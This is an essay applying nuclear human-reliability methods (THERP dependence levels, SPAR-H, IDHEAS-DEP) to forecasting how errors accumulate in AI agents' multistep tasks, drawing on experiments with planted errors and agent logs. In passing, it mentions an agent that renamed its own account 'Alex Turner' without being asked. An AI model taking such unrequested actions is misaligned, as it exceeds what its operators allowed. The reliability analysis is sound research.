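An AI agent carrying out a written plan resembles the operator with a procedure. In the database migration, the agent could skip a table, which is an error of omission, or rename the wrong column, which is an error of commission. Engineers could tabulate error rates for such actions, and they have an advantage over Swain and Guttmann because they can restore the same starting state and run the same action thousands of times. The rates would still apply only to the model and conditions they tested.

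Engineers could also measure performance shaping factors directly. Suppose vague column names double an agent's error rate and a long record of earlier work triples it. SPAR-H multiplies such effects, so the error rate with both problems should be about six times the original. They can check this by testing the agent with neither problem, with each one alone, and with both. If the rate actually rises by a factor of two or twenty, the weights should not be multiplied.

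The parallel is weaker for actions that no plan calls for. Bell and Swain asked whether people would follow each instruction correctly, and seldom considered what else they might do. That may be reasonable for trained operators with a well-tested procedure. But the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" went wrong by doing something nobody had asked for, and an event tree built only from its instructions would not have included that branch.

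It is weakest when the agent writes the plan itself. For example, an agent might plan to copy the billing records and then delete the old database, but not plan to stop the company from entering new bills during the copying. Even if it carries out every step perfectly, the new bills are lost. An analyst who built an event tree from this plan would count no errors, because the mistake is in the plan.

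A table of actions has no entry for choosing the wrong plan. Swain and Guttmann's draft includes a table for errors in preparing written procedures, which an analyst might use for an agent that knows a step is needed but forgets to write it down, but it would not help with an agent that has misunderstood the job. Human reliability analysts had the same difficulty. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) observed that risk assessments did not ordinarily include errors based on decisions, because analysts found such errors hard to imagine in advance and had no method for estimating their probability from existing data. They proposed INTENT as such a method.

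A general rate for bad plans would also be less useful than one for misread meters, because reading a meter is much the same task in any plant, whereas a plan that is safe for one database may be disastrous for another that is still in use. A diagnosis curve is a closer model than a table of actions. Engineers could measure how often an agent's plans are sound when it has more time to reason or to inspect the database. However, more time may help an agent less than it helps a crew if the agent keeps reasoning from the same false assumption and nobody challenges it.

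A forecaster can at least estimate the probability that a plan is sound separately from the probability that the agent carries it out correctly. If 90% of an agent's plans for similar migrations are sound, and it carries out a sound plan correctly 96% of the time, its chance of success is about 86%. An event tree can supply the 96%, but estimating the 90% requires people who understand the databases to review a large sample of plans. Even with flawless execution, the chance of success could not exceed 90% unless the agent caught flaws in its plans along the way.

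## Dependence: its effect on a chain of steps and THERP's five levels

The 13.3% chance of failure in Bell and Swain's coolant-leak example assumes that the operators' errors are independent. That is doubtful, since a junior operator who forgets the valve in the stairwell may well forget the rest of the order too. If the errors tend to occur together, and each is as common as before, then fewer accidents contain any error. Because a single error counts as a failure in that example, the chance of failure is then below 13.3%.

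Backups, such as the second guidance system in Carhart's missile, help less when failures occur together. Dependence can therefore make a chain of steps more reliable than the product rule predicts, and a set of safeguards less reliable.

### Bounds when the step rates are fixed

Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task wrong in 5% of runs. Its success rate is 50% if no run contains more than one error, 59.9% if the errors are independent, and 95% if they all fall in the same runs. For any set of steps, the reliability R lies between

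1 − [(1 − p1) + (1 − p2) + … + (1 − pn)] and the smallest of p1, …, pn

where each p is a step's accuracy averaged over real runs. (If the lower limit comes out negative, it is zero.)

When a main system and its backup each fail in 5% of runs, the chance that both fail in the same run is zero if their failures never coincide, 0.25% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide.

In practice, errors are more likely to cluster than to avoid one another. Under a precise version of this condition, which *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) calls association, the product is a lower bound on R. Each step scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The steps are associated if the covariance is zero or more for every pair of quantities that are calculated from these scores and never fall when a step's score goes from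 0 to 1. Roughly, this means that the two quantities in a pair do not tend to move in opposite directions.

The bound follows quickly. One such quantity is X1, the score of step 1. Another is X2 × … × Xn, which equals 1 only if all the other steps are right. Their covariance is the probability that all n steps are right minus p1 times the probability that steps 2 to n are right. Since it cannot be negative,

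P(all steps right) ≥ p1 × P(steps 2 to n right)

Repeating the argument for step 2, step 3 and so on gives R ≥ p1 × p2 × … × pn. The same reasoning applied to errors shows that the chance that all the safeguards fail is at least the product of their failure rates. The 1966 note proves this for variables with finitely many values, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) gives the general theory.

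Checking steps in pairs is not enough to establish association. In a three-step example, every run gets either no steps right or exactly two, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Each step is then right half the time, and any two steps are independent. Yet all three are never right together, although the product of their success rates is 12.5%.

Esary and colleagues also show that independent variables are associated, and that quantities that never fall when associated variables rise are associated too. So if an agent's success at each step depends on the quality of the documentation and on independent luck at that step, and neither better documentation nor better luck ever hurts, the steps are associated. A tight time limit could break this condition, because extra care at one step leaves less time for another, and the product could then be too high.

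### Shared causes and errors that spread

The theorem is about accuracy averaged over real runs. Whether the product is close to the true success rate depends on why errors occur together, as two versions of the ten-step task show.

In one version, the documentation is wrong in one run out of ten. In those runs the agent gets each step right half the time, and in the rest it makes no errors. Its accuracy at every step averages 95% across runs, and it completes the task in 90% of them, whereas the product rule predicts 59.9%.

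In the other version, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time if every earlier step was right, but after one error it gets every later step wrong. The success rate is 59.9%, the same as with independent errors, because the later errors occur only in runs that have already failed. Those errors do lower the average accuracy over real runs, which falls from 95% at the first step to 60% at the tenth. Multiplying the ten averages predicts a success rate of only 6%, which is a valid lower bound but too low to be useful.

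An engineer who tested each step alone, with a typical mix of documentation and a correct starting point, would measure a 95% success rate in both versions. Multiplying the steps' rates would correctly estimate the whole chain's success rate if errors spread from step to step, but would underestimate it by 30 percentage points if errors share a cause.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, make much the same distinction for nuclear operators. If two actions use the same procedure, failing at one is evidence that the procedure is confusing, which raises the estimated risk for the other. A failed diagnosis can also change the conditions for the next action by adding stress or using up time. Their method represents the two mechanisms with different structures in a network of causes and effects.

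Swain and Guttmann had described both kinds of dependence in their draft handbook but decided that separating them was not very useful in practice, because they wanted the probability of a second failure after a first, and either kind can raise it. The distinction matters more for forecasting success on long tasks, because only a shared cause gives a reason to expect a higher success rate than the product of the steps' isolated accuracies.

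### THERP's rule

THERP gives analysts a formula for use when they lack data on how one action affects the next. Let N be the HEP of an action considered by itself, and n = 1 − N its chance of success. The dependence coefficient d runs from 0 to 1. Then

P(failure after failure) = d + (1 − d)N

P(success after success) = d + (1 − d)n

The THERP handbook has five levels of dependence: zero (d = 0), low (1/20), moderate (1/7), high (1/2) and complete (1). If a step has failure probability N on its own, its failure probability after the previous step fails is d + (1 − d)N. The handbook writes this as (1 + 19N)/20 for low dependence and (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate. Its text rounds the moderate level to 15%.

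One way to picture the rule is that the second action copies the outcome of the first with probability d, and otherwise succeeds or fails on its own with its usual probabilities. If every step has the same HEP, the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain, meaning that each outcome depends on the past only through the step just before it. The average error rate stays at N, because a copied outcome is an error with probability N and so is a fresh one:

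dN + (1 − d)N = N

The rule therefore makes errors cluster without making them more common. According to a theorem by Esary and colleagues, a two-state chain is associated if its probabilities of staying in each state add up to at least 1. Here they add up to 1 + d, so the chain is associated.

The chance that all k steps are right is n × [d + (1 − d)n]^(k − 1). The table applies this formula to 100 steps that are each 99% accurate on average. The last column is for a different task, in which one person acts and another checks the result, each with an HEP of 1%.

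| Level of dependence | d | All 100 steps right | Action and check both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 37% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | 38% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 42% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 99% | 1% |

Low dependence hardly affects the chain, since it raises accuracy after a correct step only from 99% to 99.05%. But it makes an uncaught error about six times as likely. In Swain and Guttmann's example, three tasks have HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. Dependence raises the chance of getting all three right from 99.1% to 99.4%, and the chance of getting all three wrong from one in 67 million to about one in 38,000.

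In the coolant-leak example, an analyst who judged the junior operator's three tasks to be highly dependent would lower the estimated chance of failure from 13.3% to 9.6%.

When the analyst applies the rule from one step to the next, the effect of an error fades quickly. With an HEP of 1% and high dependence, an error raises the chance of an error at the next step to 50.5%, but ten steps after the original error the chance is back to 1.1%. The rule therefore describes the 60-step database migration poorly, because an error at step 12 raised the chance of an error at step 40 to 90%. Dependence passed from step to step through the 27 steps in between would not produce that increase.

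Swain and Guttmann knew that considering only the preceding task was not entirely valid, and they estimated the probabilities directly when they thought earlier tasks mattered. In one example, a technician uses test equipment to calibrate three instruments and sets the equipment up wrongly 1% of the time. The technician then adjusts the first instrument to match the faulty equipment. They assumed that when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious and finds the mistake nine times in ten. Otherwise, the technician miscalibrates all three. The probability of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, whereas three independent errors of 1% would coincide once in a million. An engineer could likewise link step 40 of the migration directly to step 12.

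### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to consider how close two actions are in time and space, and how closely the operator associates them. If two people are involved, the analyst also considers how similar they are in training, status and responsibility. For example, if an operator always turns two switches together, one with each hand, an operator who forgets one will forget the other, so dependence is complete for errors of omission. It may be much lower for errors of commission if the switches turn in opposite directions.

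Their example of a tax return shows that one person's work can call for several levels of dependence. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately checks the sum in the same order will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Checking from the bottom up makes dependence low, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day, the second addition is practically independent of the first. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably read it the same way the next day, so dependence remains high or complete.

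THERP usually assigns zero dependence to the separate steps of a written procedure, provided that the operator has started the task and is using the instructions. The chain therefore follows the plain product rule in much of an ordinary THERP analysis, and dependence applies to actions that people perform as a group and to people's checks on one another.

If two levels of dependence seem equally plausible, the handbook advises taking the higher. This is cautious when assessing backups, but Swain and Guttmann point out that it also makes the estimated chance of every step succeeding more optimistic. The lower level is therefore the more cautious choice when forecasting whether an agent will complete 100 steps without an error, while the higher is more cautious when estimating whether a reviewer will miss the agent's errors.

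SPAR-H, the simpler method that rates a whole event at once, borrowed THERP's dependence levels. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, warn that THERP's reasoning about dependence does not automatically apply to SPAR-H, because THERP deals with small actions such as turning switches, while a SPAR-H event may contain dozens of them. They expect SPAR-H events to be independent normally, and want analysts to give a reason for assuming dependence. The same crew acting twice in the same place within a short time is not a sufficient reason by itself.

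The reason they look for is a misunderstanding of the situation that lasts from one event to the next. They distinguish a slip, in which an operator who understands the situation does the wrong thing, from a mistake, in which the operator misunderstands it. A slip does not make the next error more likely, but a mistake does, unless something makes the operator reconsider. That could be an alarm, a colleague with a fresh view or even a trip to the restroom, as long as the operator does not explain away the new information.

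This distinction applies to agents. If an agent mistypes a column name once, its later choices may be unaffected, but if it mistakes a column of account numbers for customer numbers, it will probably repeat the error in every query that uses the column. A log that records only "wrong column" would not show which had happened, so an engineer estimating dependence needs to find out why the agent made the error.

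### Backups and minimum values

Nuclear analysts worry about dependence mainly because a serious accident usually requires several things to go wrong together. A crew might fail to start the main cooling system, then fail to start a second one, then fail to restore power. If each failure has a probability of 1% and the failures are independent, the probability of all three is one in a million. With high dependence from each failure to the next, it is about one in 390. An analyst who assumes independence could therefore dismiss an accident that deserves attention.

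*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) lists ways operators can fail at several backups in a row. A crew may misunderstand the plant's condition and dismiss the readings that contradict its view. It may miss the one signal that calls for several different responses. New distractions may arrive faster than the crew can deal with them. The paper cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination.

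Because a model cannot include every such cause, some analysts set a minimum for the joint HEP, the probability that all the human actions in an accident sequence fail. American guidance on good practice suggests that it should not go below about one in 100,000 without a justification. The reason given is that a rare event outside the model, such as a heart attack, could always make several actions fail at once. Later guidance sometimes lowers the minimum to one in a million. Presley and colleagues think the original authors may have meant the figure as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

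Applying the floor everywhere causes its own problems. Suppose two accident sequences begin with the same event and share two of their three human failures, and the analyst raises both joint HEPs to one in 100,000. Adding them gives two in 100,000. But if the floor represents a single heart attack that would cause both sequences, the right total is one in 100,000. The floor can also make a plant with five chances to recover look no safer than one with two or three, and it doesn't show managers what to fix.

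A floor on the estimated failure probability is still a sensible precaution when an engineer multiplies the failure rates of an agent and several automated checks and gets one in a billion. A misleading specification could cause them all to fail, and might be far more common than one in a billion.

### Where the five levels came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgement and called them interim values. They first considered spacing them on a logarithmic scale, but two tasks with HEPs of 0.003 and low dependence would then both fail only about four times in 100,000, which they thought unrealistically rare. They also tried values of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%. With HEPs of 1%, moving from zero to low dependence then made a joint failure 25 times as likely, which they thought was too large an increase. They settled on values that produced results they found believable. They put no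 level between high and complete dependence, because the joint probability can at most double between the two.

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that these levels cover the range unevenly and leave out negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has just failed to start pump A may take extra care with pump B. Swain and Guttmann recognised this possibility but considered it rare in nuclear plants. Herberger and Boring propose levels at one half, one quarter and one eighth of the distance from independence to the strongest possible dependence, for both positive and negative dependence.

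They also argue that THERP's rule breaks the laws of probability unless both events are equally likely. In their example, event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04. B can therefore happen in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7%, of the cases in which A happens, but THERP would allow any value up to 100%.

The contradiction arises from treating 0.04 as the overall rate of B. Swain and Guttmann define the HEP in their rule as the rate for a task in isolation, and the rule then implies a different overall rate. If the first task has an HEP of N1 and the second an HEP of N2, the second goes wrong overall with probability

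dN1 + (1 − d)N2

This is consistent, but it can be implausible. Suppose an agent's task includes rewriting a difficult query, a step that fails 20% of the time when tested alone, and the step before it is a simple export that fails 0.1% of the time. With high dependence, the rule cuts the rewrite's overall failure rate to about 10% merely because an easy step precedes it.

The same effect appears in a handbook example, where an operator restores three valves after maintenance. The system needs the third valve and at least one of the other two. The HEP is 1% for each of the first two valves and 5% for the third. Assuming high dependence lowers the estimated chance of system failure from 5.1% to 3.8%, and much of that reduction comes from a drop in the third valve's overall error rate from 5% to 3%. A forecaster who uses THERP's rule on a chain of unequal steps should check whether such a drop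 makes sense.

### IDHEAS-DEP: asking what the first failure changes

American nuclear regulators have developed an alternative to the five levels. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask the analyst to identify what the first failure changes about the second action, and to recalculate the second HEP under the new conditions. They distinguish three types of dependence:

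- **Consequential:** the first failure changes the situation, for example by leaving less time.
- **Resource-sharing:** both actions need the same limited staff, tools, water or electricity.
- **Cognitive:** the misunderstanding behind the first failure also affects the second action.

If an agent gives a column the wrong name, the error may make later queries fail, repairs may use up a limited budget, and a wrong idea of what the column contains may affect other decisions. An engineer could look for evidence of each of these effects.

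*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), by the same three authors, summarises the procedure. The analyst first checks whether the two actions share a function or system, a procedure, a location or staff, and whether they are close in time. If none of these applies, the actions are independent. Dependence is complete only if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to correct the problem in between.

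Between those extremes, the analyst can either recalculate the HEP in detail or use a quick screening method. Screening gives each way in which the first failure could affect the second action an impact value. For a wrong understanding carried over between actions on the same system, the values are 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The analyst can discount an effect with a good reason, such as a second crew that would probably notice the mistake. If the second action has an HEP of 1% and one effect has a value of 0.1, the new HEP is

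1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.1) = 10.9%

This is the same calculation as THERP's rule for failure after failure, with 0.1 in place of d. But here the analyst has to justify each effect separately and can combine several. A further effect of 0.05 would raise the HEP to 15.4%.

Kichline and colleagues also depart from THERP by considering only increases in the second HEP, because current practice gives no credit for earlier successes. An action that follows a success keeps its individual HEP, so the chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the individual success rates, however strongly one error leads to another. That works when one error causes later ones, but it underestimates success when a shared cause, such as wrong documentation, concentrates the errors in a few runs.

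### An attempt to measure the coefficient

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that analysts have used THERP's equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. They replace the five levels with a continuous coefficient and solve the equation for it. If the first action failed in w trials, both actions failed in m of those trials, and the second action has a base HEP of k, then

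d = (m/w − k) / (1 − k)

They applied this to students who used a simplified reactor simulator to raise power from 2% to 50%, because professional operators had made too few errors on it to give useful data. They estimated d for eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials per pair. The estimates were 1 for two pairs, about 0.5 for three, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other three. All eight are above THERP's moderate level of 1/7.

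Yang and Park then looked for features of the pairs that could predict d. A regression on six features accounted for 36.5% of the variation. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, and about 40 points lower when they were different types of task. But it was 28 points higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be parts of one continuous task, such as a diagnosis and the action based on it.

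These results are too uncertain to replace THERP's values. Each estimate relies on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so a single student's result could change it greatly. All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero.

The choice of base HEP is a bigger problem. Yang and Park wanted a value unaffected by earlier actions and could not get one from their data, so they used SPAR-H's standard value of 0.001. But the first actions in these pairs failed in 6% to 33% of trials. For one pair, the second action failed in 53% of the trials in which the first had failed, which gives a d of 0.53. That second action failed in 33% of all trials. Using this rate as the base would lower d to about 0.30, although the rate may itself include some dependence. With a base of 0.001, the method treats nearly all the students' difficulty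 with the second action as an effect of the first.

An engineer can avoid this problem by starting some of an agent's runs from a correct state and others from a state with a planted error. The first group gives the base error rate, and comparing it with the second group's error rate shows how much the planted error changes the agent's later work.

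## Do a language model's errors make further errors more likely?

Errors bunched late in an agent's run have three possible explanations. The agent may become less accurate as the run gets longer, even if everything so far is correct. An early error may have made later ones more likely, which is contagion. Or the run may have been hard throughout, for example because the documentation was wrong.

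The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Splitting the job into shorter pieces helps if length is the problem, and removing errors from the agent's record helps if earlier errors make later ones more likely. Neither helps if the documentation is wrong.

### When contagion affects the success rate

By the chain rule, the chance that all 60 steps of the database migration go right depends only on the model's accuracy at each step when all earlier steps were correct. If the first error makes the whole migration fail, the success rate is therefore the same whether or not errors make further errors more likely.

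Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time after a correct history, but only 90% of the time once it has made an error. Its chance of an error-free migration is 55%, the same as it would be without this contagion. If the migration can succeed despite one error but not two, perhaps because a colleague will fix a single wrong column at the end, contagion lowers the success rate from 88% to 61%. Contagion therefore lowers the success rate only when the migration can succeed despite an error, whereas a decline in accuracy with length lowers it in both cases.

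This argument affects how to read *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, which attributed its steep success curves to errors that influence one another. The models had to replace letters by a rule, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The curves were steeper than an exponential on all 19 combinations of model and task. For an answer of N items, the paper describes the chance of getting every item right as

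exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

where β₀ is a basic error rate and α measures how fast errors accumulate. A plain exponential has α = 1, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Three other formulas fitted the data about as well.

But an answer counted as correct only if every item was right, so nothing that happened after the first wrong item could change the score. The models must have become less accurate after a correct start, either at later positions or in longer tasks. (Contagion could still play a part in a model's hidden reasoning, if the model repairs some errors before it writes the answer.)

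Gemini 2.5 Pro handled longer symbol strings when the task was split. It got half of its answers fully right at a length of about 80 with the string whole, 136 with the string cut into two pieces, and 155 with three. This is what one would expect if accuracy falls with length and the model starts afresh on each piece.

### Planting errors in a running total

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a task's length from the effect of earlier errors, using a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common English words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning.

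All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Contagion did not affect that result, because by the chain rule the chance of a run without mistakes depends only on the accuracy of each turn after a correct history. That accuracy averaged no more than about 95.5% over the 15 turns. The first turn is easier than the others because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, but less accurate when they had to keep a running total.

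Sinha and colleagues scored individual turns more leniently. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. One error therefore did not make every later turn count as wrong, but accuracy still declined as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a language model to produce likely continuations of a text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

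Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer, but model size did not reduce the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors planted in it increased.

Thinking made a much bigger difference. A thinking model has been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

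Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps were still susceptible to planted errors. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checking used up the space available for text, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing a model only the most recent turns did help. That is possible with a running total because the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent at step 40 of the migration needs the column names it chose at step 12.

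Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the product rule, those figures correspond to an accuracy per addition of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six. These models are now old, and a single-turn test does not measure the effect of mistakes in earlier turns.

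More recent experiments also found both effects. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) edited single items in models' long answers to problems such as matrix multiplication, where each item has one right value. The accuracy of later items depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct, and less on the items just before them. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, but only up to a limit.

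### Wrong values that persist

An error can also spoil later results without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task with thinking turned off. Each record contains a short code and two numbers. The model replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals and the sum of the two numbers, or reports a duplicate if the code has appeared before. Serval scored each part of the reply separately over 20 runs.

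The model clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates. Among runs that had not yet made such an error, the error rate per step rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterward. Errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, and the count was right at all 8,000 steps.

Contagion is unlikely to be the main cause of the late rise. When Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history, errors with duplicates still became more frequent, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although this is based on only eight errors. The later steps were also harder, because a code can reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and by then the model has many more old codes to confuse with a new one. The model did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier.

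In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the model's count once, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one at each step from the wrong count, so every later count was wrong even though the additions were correct. The lenient score that Sinha and colleagues used would record one error here, while a comparison with the true count would record an error at every line from then on.

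The same ambiguity arises in the migration. If the agent misnames a column at step 12 and then uses that name consistently, ten later queries may be wrong because of a single mistake. An engineer who counts wrong queries would conclude that an error makes further errors much more likely, but one who counts only new mistakes would find no such effect. The number of wrong queries matters for forecasting whether the migration succeeds. The number of new mistakes matters more for estimating the repair work, since correcting one name might fix all ten queries.

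Serval also found that adding text to the model's input can cause errors. A block of irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs, but had a much smaller effect, if any, on codes and sums. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors with duplicates by about three-quarters on one of the two machines Serval used, but it also caused counting errors in every run. But when Serval stated the true count before each record, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs of 200 steps, despite the irrelevant text. Without that reminder, 15 of the 20 runs went wrong. So a long record can cause errors even if everything in it is true, at least for a small model on an artificial task.

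### Deviations and failed edits in agent logs

For more realistic tasks, the evidence comes mostly from logs. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as Google Calendar and Notion. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. The analysis covers the 515 model-task pairs with at least one success and at least one failure.

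A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation if the previous call was one, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and has a 95% confidence interval of 20.2 to 25.2 points. Lee compared calls within the same run, so runs that deviate often from start to finish do not inflate the estimate. The effect was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded.

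In one of Lee's examples, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone on GitHub. It finished in six steps in a successful run. In a failed run, it took the same first five steps, then chose a different tool for reading a web page, made 32 further deviations and never wrote the required file.

However, a deviation may not be an error. The unusual tool may work just as well, and an agent that uses it to read three pages makes three deviations in a row. Agents also retried the same tool after about 47% of failed calls, in both successful and unsuccessful runs, which would produce consecutive deviations even if the agent were not becoming more confused. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved in a run could cause both the deviations and the failure.

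Older data on coding agents show a similar pattern. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an agent that used GPT-4 Turbo to fix bugs in real software. In 51.7% of its 2,294 runs, at least one edit failed. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure. These two rates imply that about 22% of edits failed at first, and that at least 43% of those failed again on the next try.

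The drop doesn't necessarily mean that one failure caused the next, because edits that fail once are likely to be the difficult ones. The agent's software also rejected edits that would have introduced a serious error, so many failed edits left the file unchanged. If those edits made later failures more likely, the effect must have come from the record of the failed attempt.

Studies of failed runs show how an error can persist and contribute to failure. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that in 74 of them the agents had kept and reused a wrong belief or other wrong information. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Neither study included successful runs, so the figures do not measure how often agents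 make such errors and still succeed.

### Fitting THERP's rule

THERP's dependence coefficient d is easy to estimate from a log because, under THERP's rule, the error rate after an error exceeds the rate after a success by exactly d. If we treat deviations as errors, Lee's 22.7-point difference gives a d of about 0.23, between THERP's moderate (1/7) and high (1/2) levels. Comparing calls within short runs tends to lower such an estimate, here perhaps by 0.05, so 0.28 is also plausible. If first attempts at an edit mostly follow a success, the figures for SWE-agent give a d of at least 0.21.

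It is tempting to put d = 0.23 into a forecast, but the rule fits language models badly in three ways.

One problem is that THERP keeps the average error rate fixed. Suppose an engineer tests each step of the migration alone, finds an error rate of 1%, and applies the rule with d = 0.23. To keep the average at 1%, the rule lowers the error rate after a correct step to 0.77%, and so predicts that 63% of migrations will be free of errors. But if errors are contagious, they add further errors only to migrations that have already gone wrong. The error rate after a correct step is still 1%, so only 55% of migrations will be free of errors.

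The rule also depends only on the previous step, so runs of deviations should be short. If each deviation has about a 41% chance of being followed by another (the baseline of 18.1% plus 22.7 points), 32 further deviations in a row should occur less than once in a trillion tries, but GLM-4.6 produced such a run. The experiments with planted errors also suggest that earlier steps matter, since accuracy depended on the share of errors in the whole history.

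Finally, the rule does not separate contagion from shared difficulty. Suppose an agent deviates on 3% of calls in half of its runs and on 44% in the other half, and the calls within each run are independent. Across all runs, the agent deviates on 41% of calls that follow a deviation and 18% of calls that follow an ordinary call. These rates almost exactly match Lee's, even though no deviation causes another. Lee's comparison within runs rules out this explanation, but the pattern could still come from a hard stretch in the middle of a run where the agent needs unusual tools for several calls.

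Shared difficulty is a serious alternative explanation because tasks differ so much in how hard they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that try to predict whether a run will fail. A common score for such a program is the chance that it gives a random failed run a higher risk than a random successful one, so guessing scores 50%. A predictor that used only how often each model failed each task scored up to 94.5% when all the tasks were pooled. Among runs of one model on one task, that predictor could only score 50%, and programs that used the early part of the run scored only 50% to 55%.

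Prediction within a task improved later in the run. Similarly, in Lee's data, successful and failed runs of the same task differed little in their choice of tools until after the halfway point. Both results are consistent with contagion that builds up gradually, but also with a difficult stretch late in the task that only some runs get through.

### What planted errors can show

An experiment with planted errors avoids this ambiguity because the engineer decides which runs contain the error. In a log, errors are more common in hard runs, so a run with an early error is also more likely to be a hard one. If the engineer instead takes one database and assigns histories to runs at random, the runs with and without the error are equally hard on average. Three comparisons at step 40 of the migration would then separate the effects:

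| What the engineer compares | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A short correct history and a long correct history, with the same database | Length |
| A long correct history and an equally long one with a planted error, with the same database | Contagion |
| Different databases, each with a long correct history | Difficulty |

The engineer can also plant the wrong column name only in the agent's record, where any harm comes from what the agent reads about its earlier work, or only in the database, where it comes from the state of the job.

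An agent's own errors can share a cause that planted errors lack. An agent that misread a column's description at step 12 is likely to misread it again at step 40, whereas an agent that encounters a planted mistake may have understood the description. The experiment therefore measures only how much existing errors lead to new ones, and will underestimate how often natural errors occur together.

Correct histories need similar care. Suppose again that half the databases are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 2% chance of error per step. If the engineer supplies a correct history for every database, the error rate at step 60 averages 1%. But among runs that reached step 60 without an error, most have easy databases, and the error rate is only 0.47%. Multiplying the average accuracies from supplied histories would therefore predict a 55% success rate, when the true rate is 65%.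 To avoid this mistake, the engineer can multiply the step accuracies for each database separately and then average the products.

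## Recovery: how caught errors change the forecast

If an engineer plants a wrong column name in the migration, the agent will sometimes notice it, rename the column and finish the job correctly. Under the product rule, that run counts as a failure unless the analyst gives credit for recovery. Too little credit makes a forecast pessimistic, but nuclear analysts have worried more about giving too much.

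### Recovery credit in THERP

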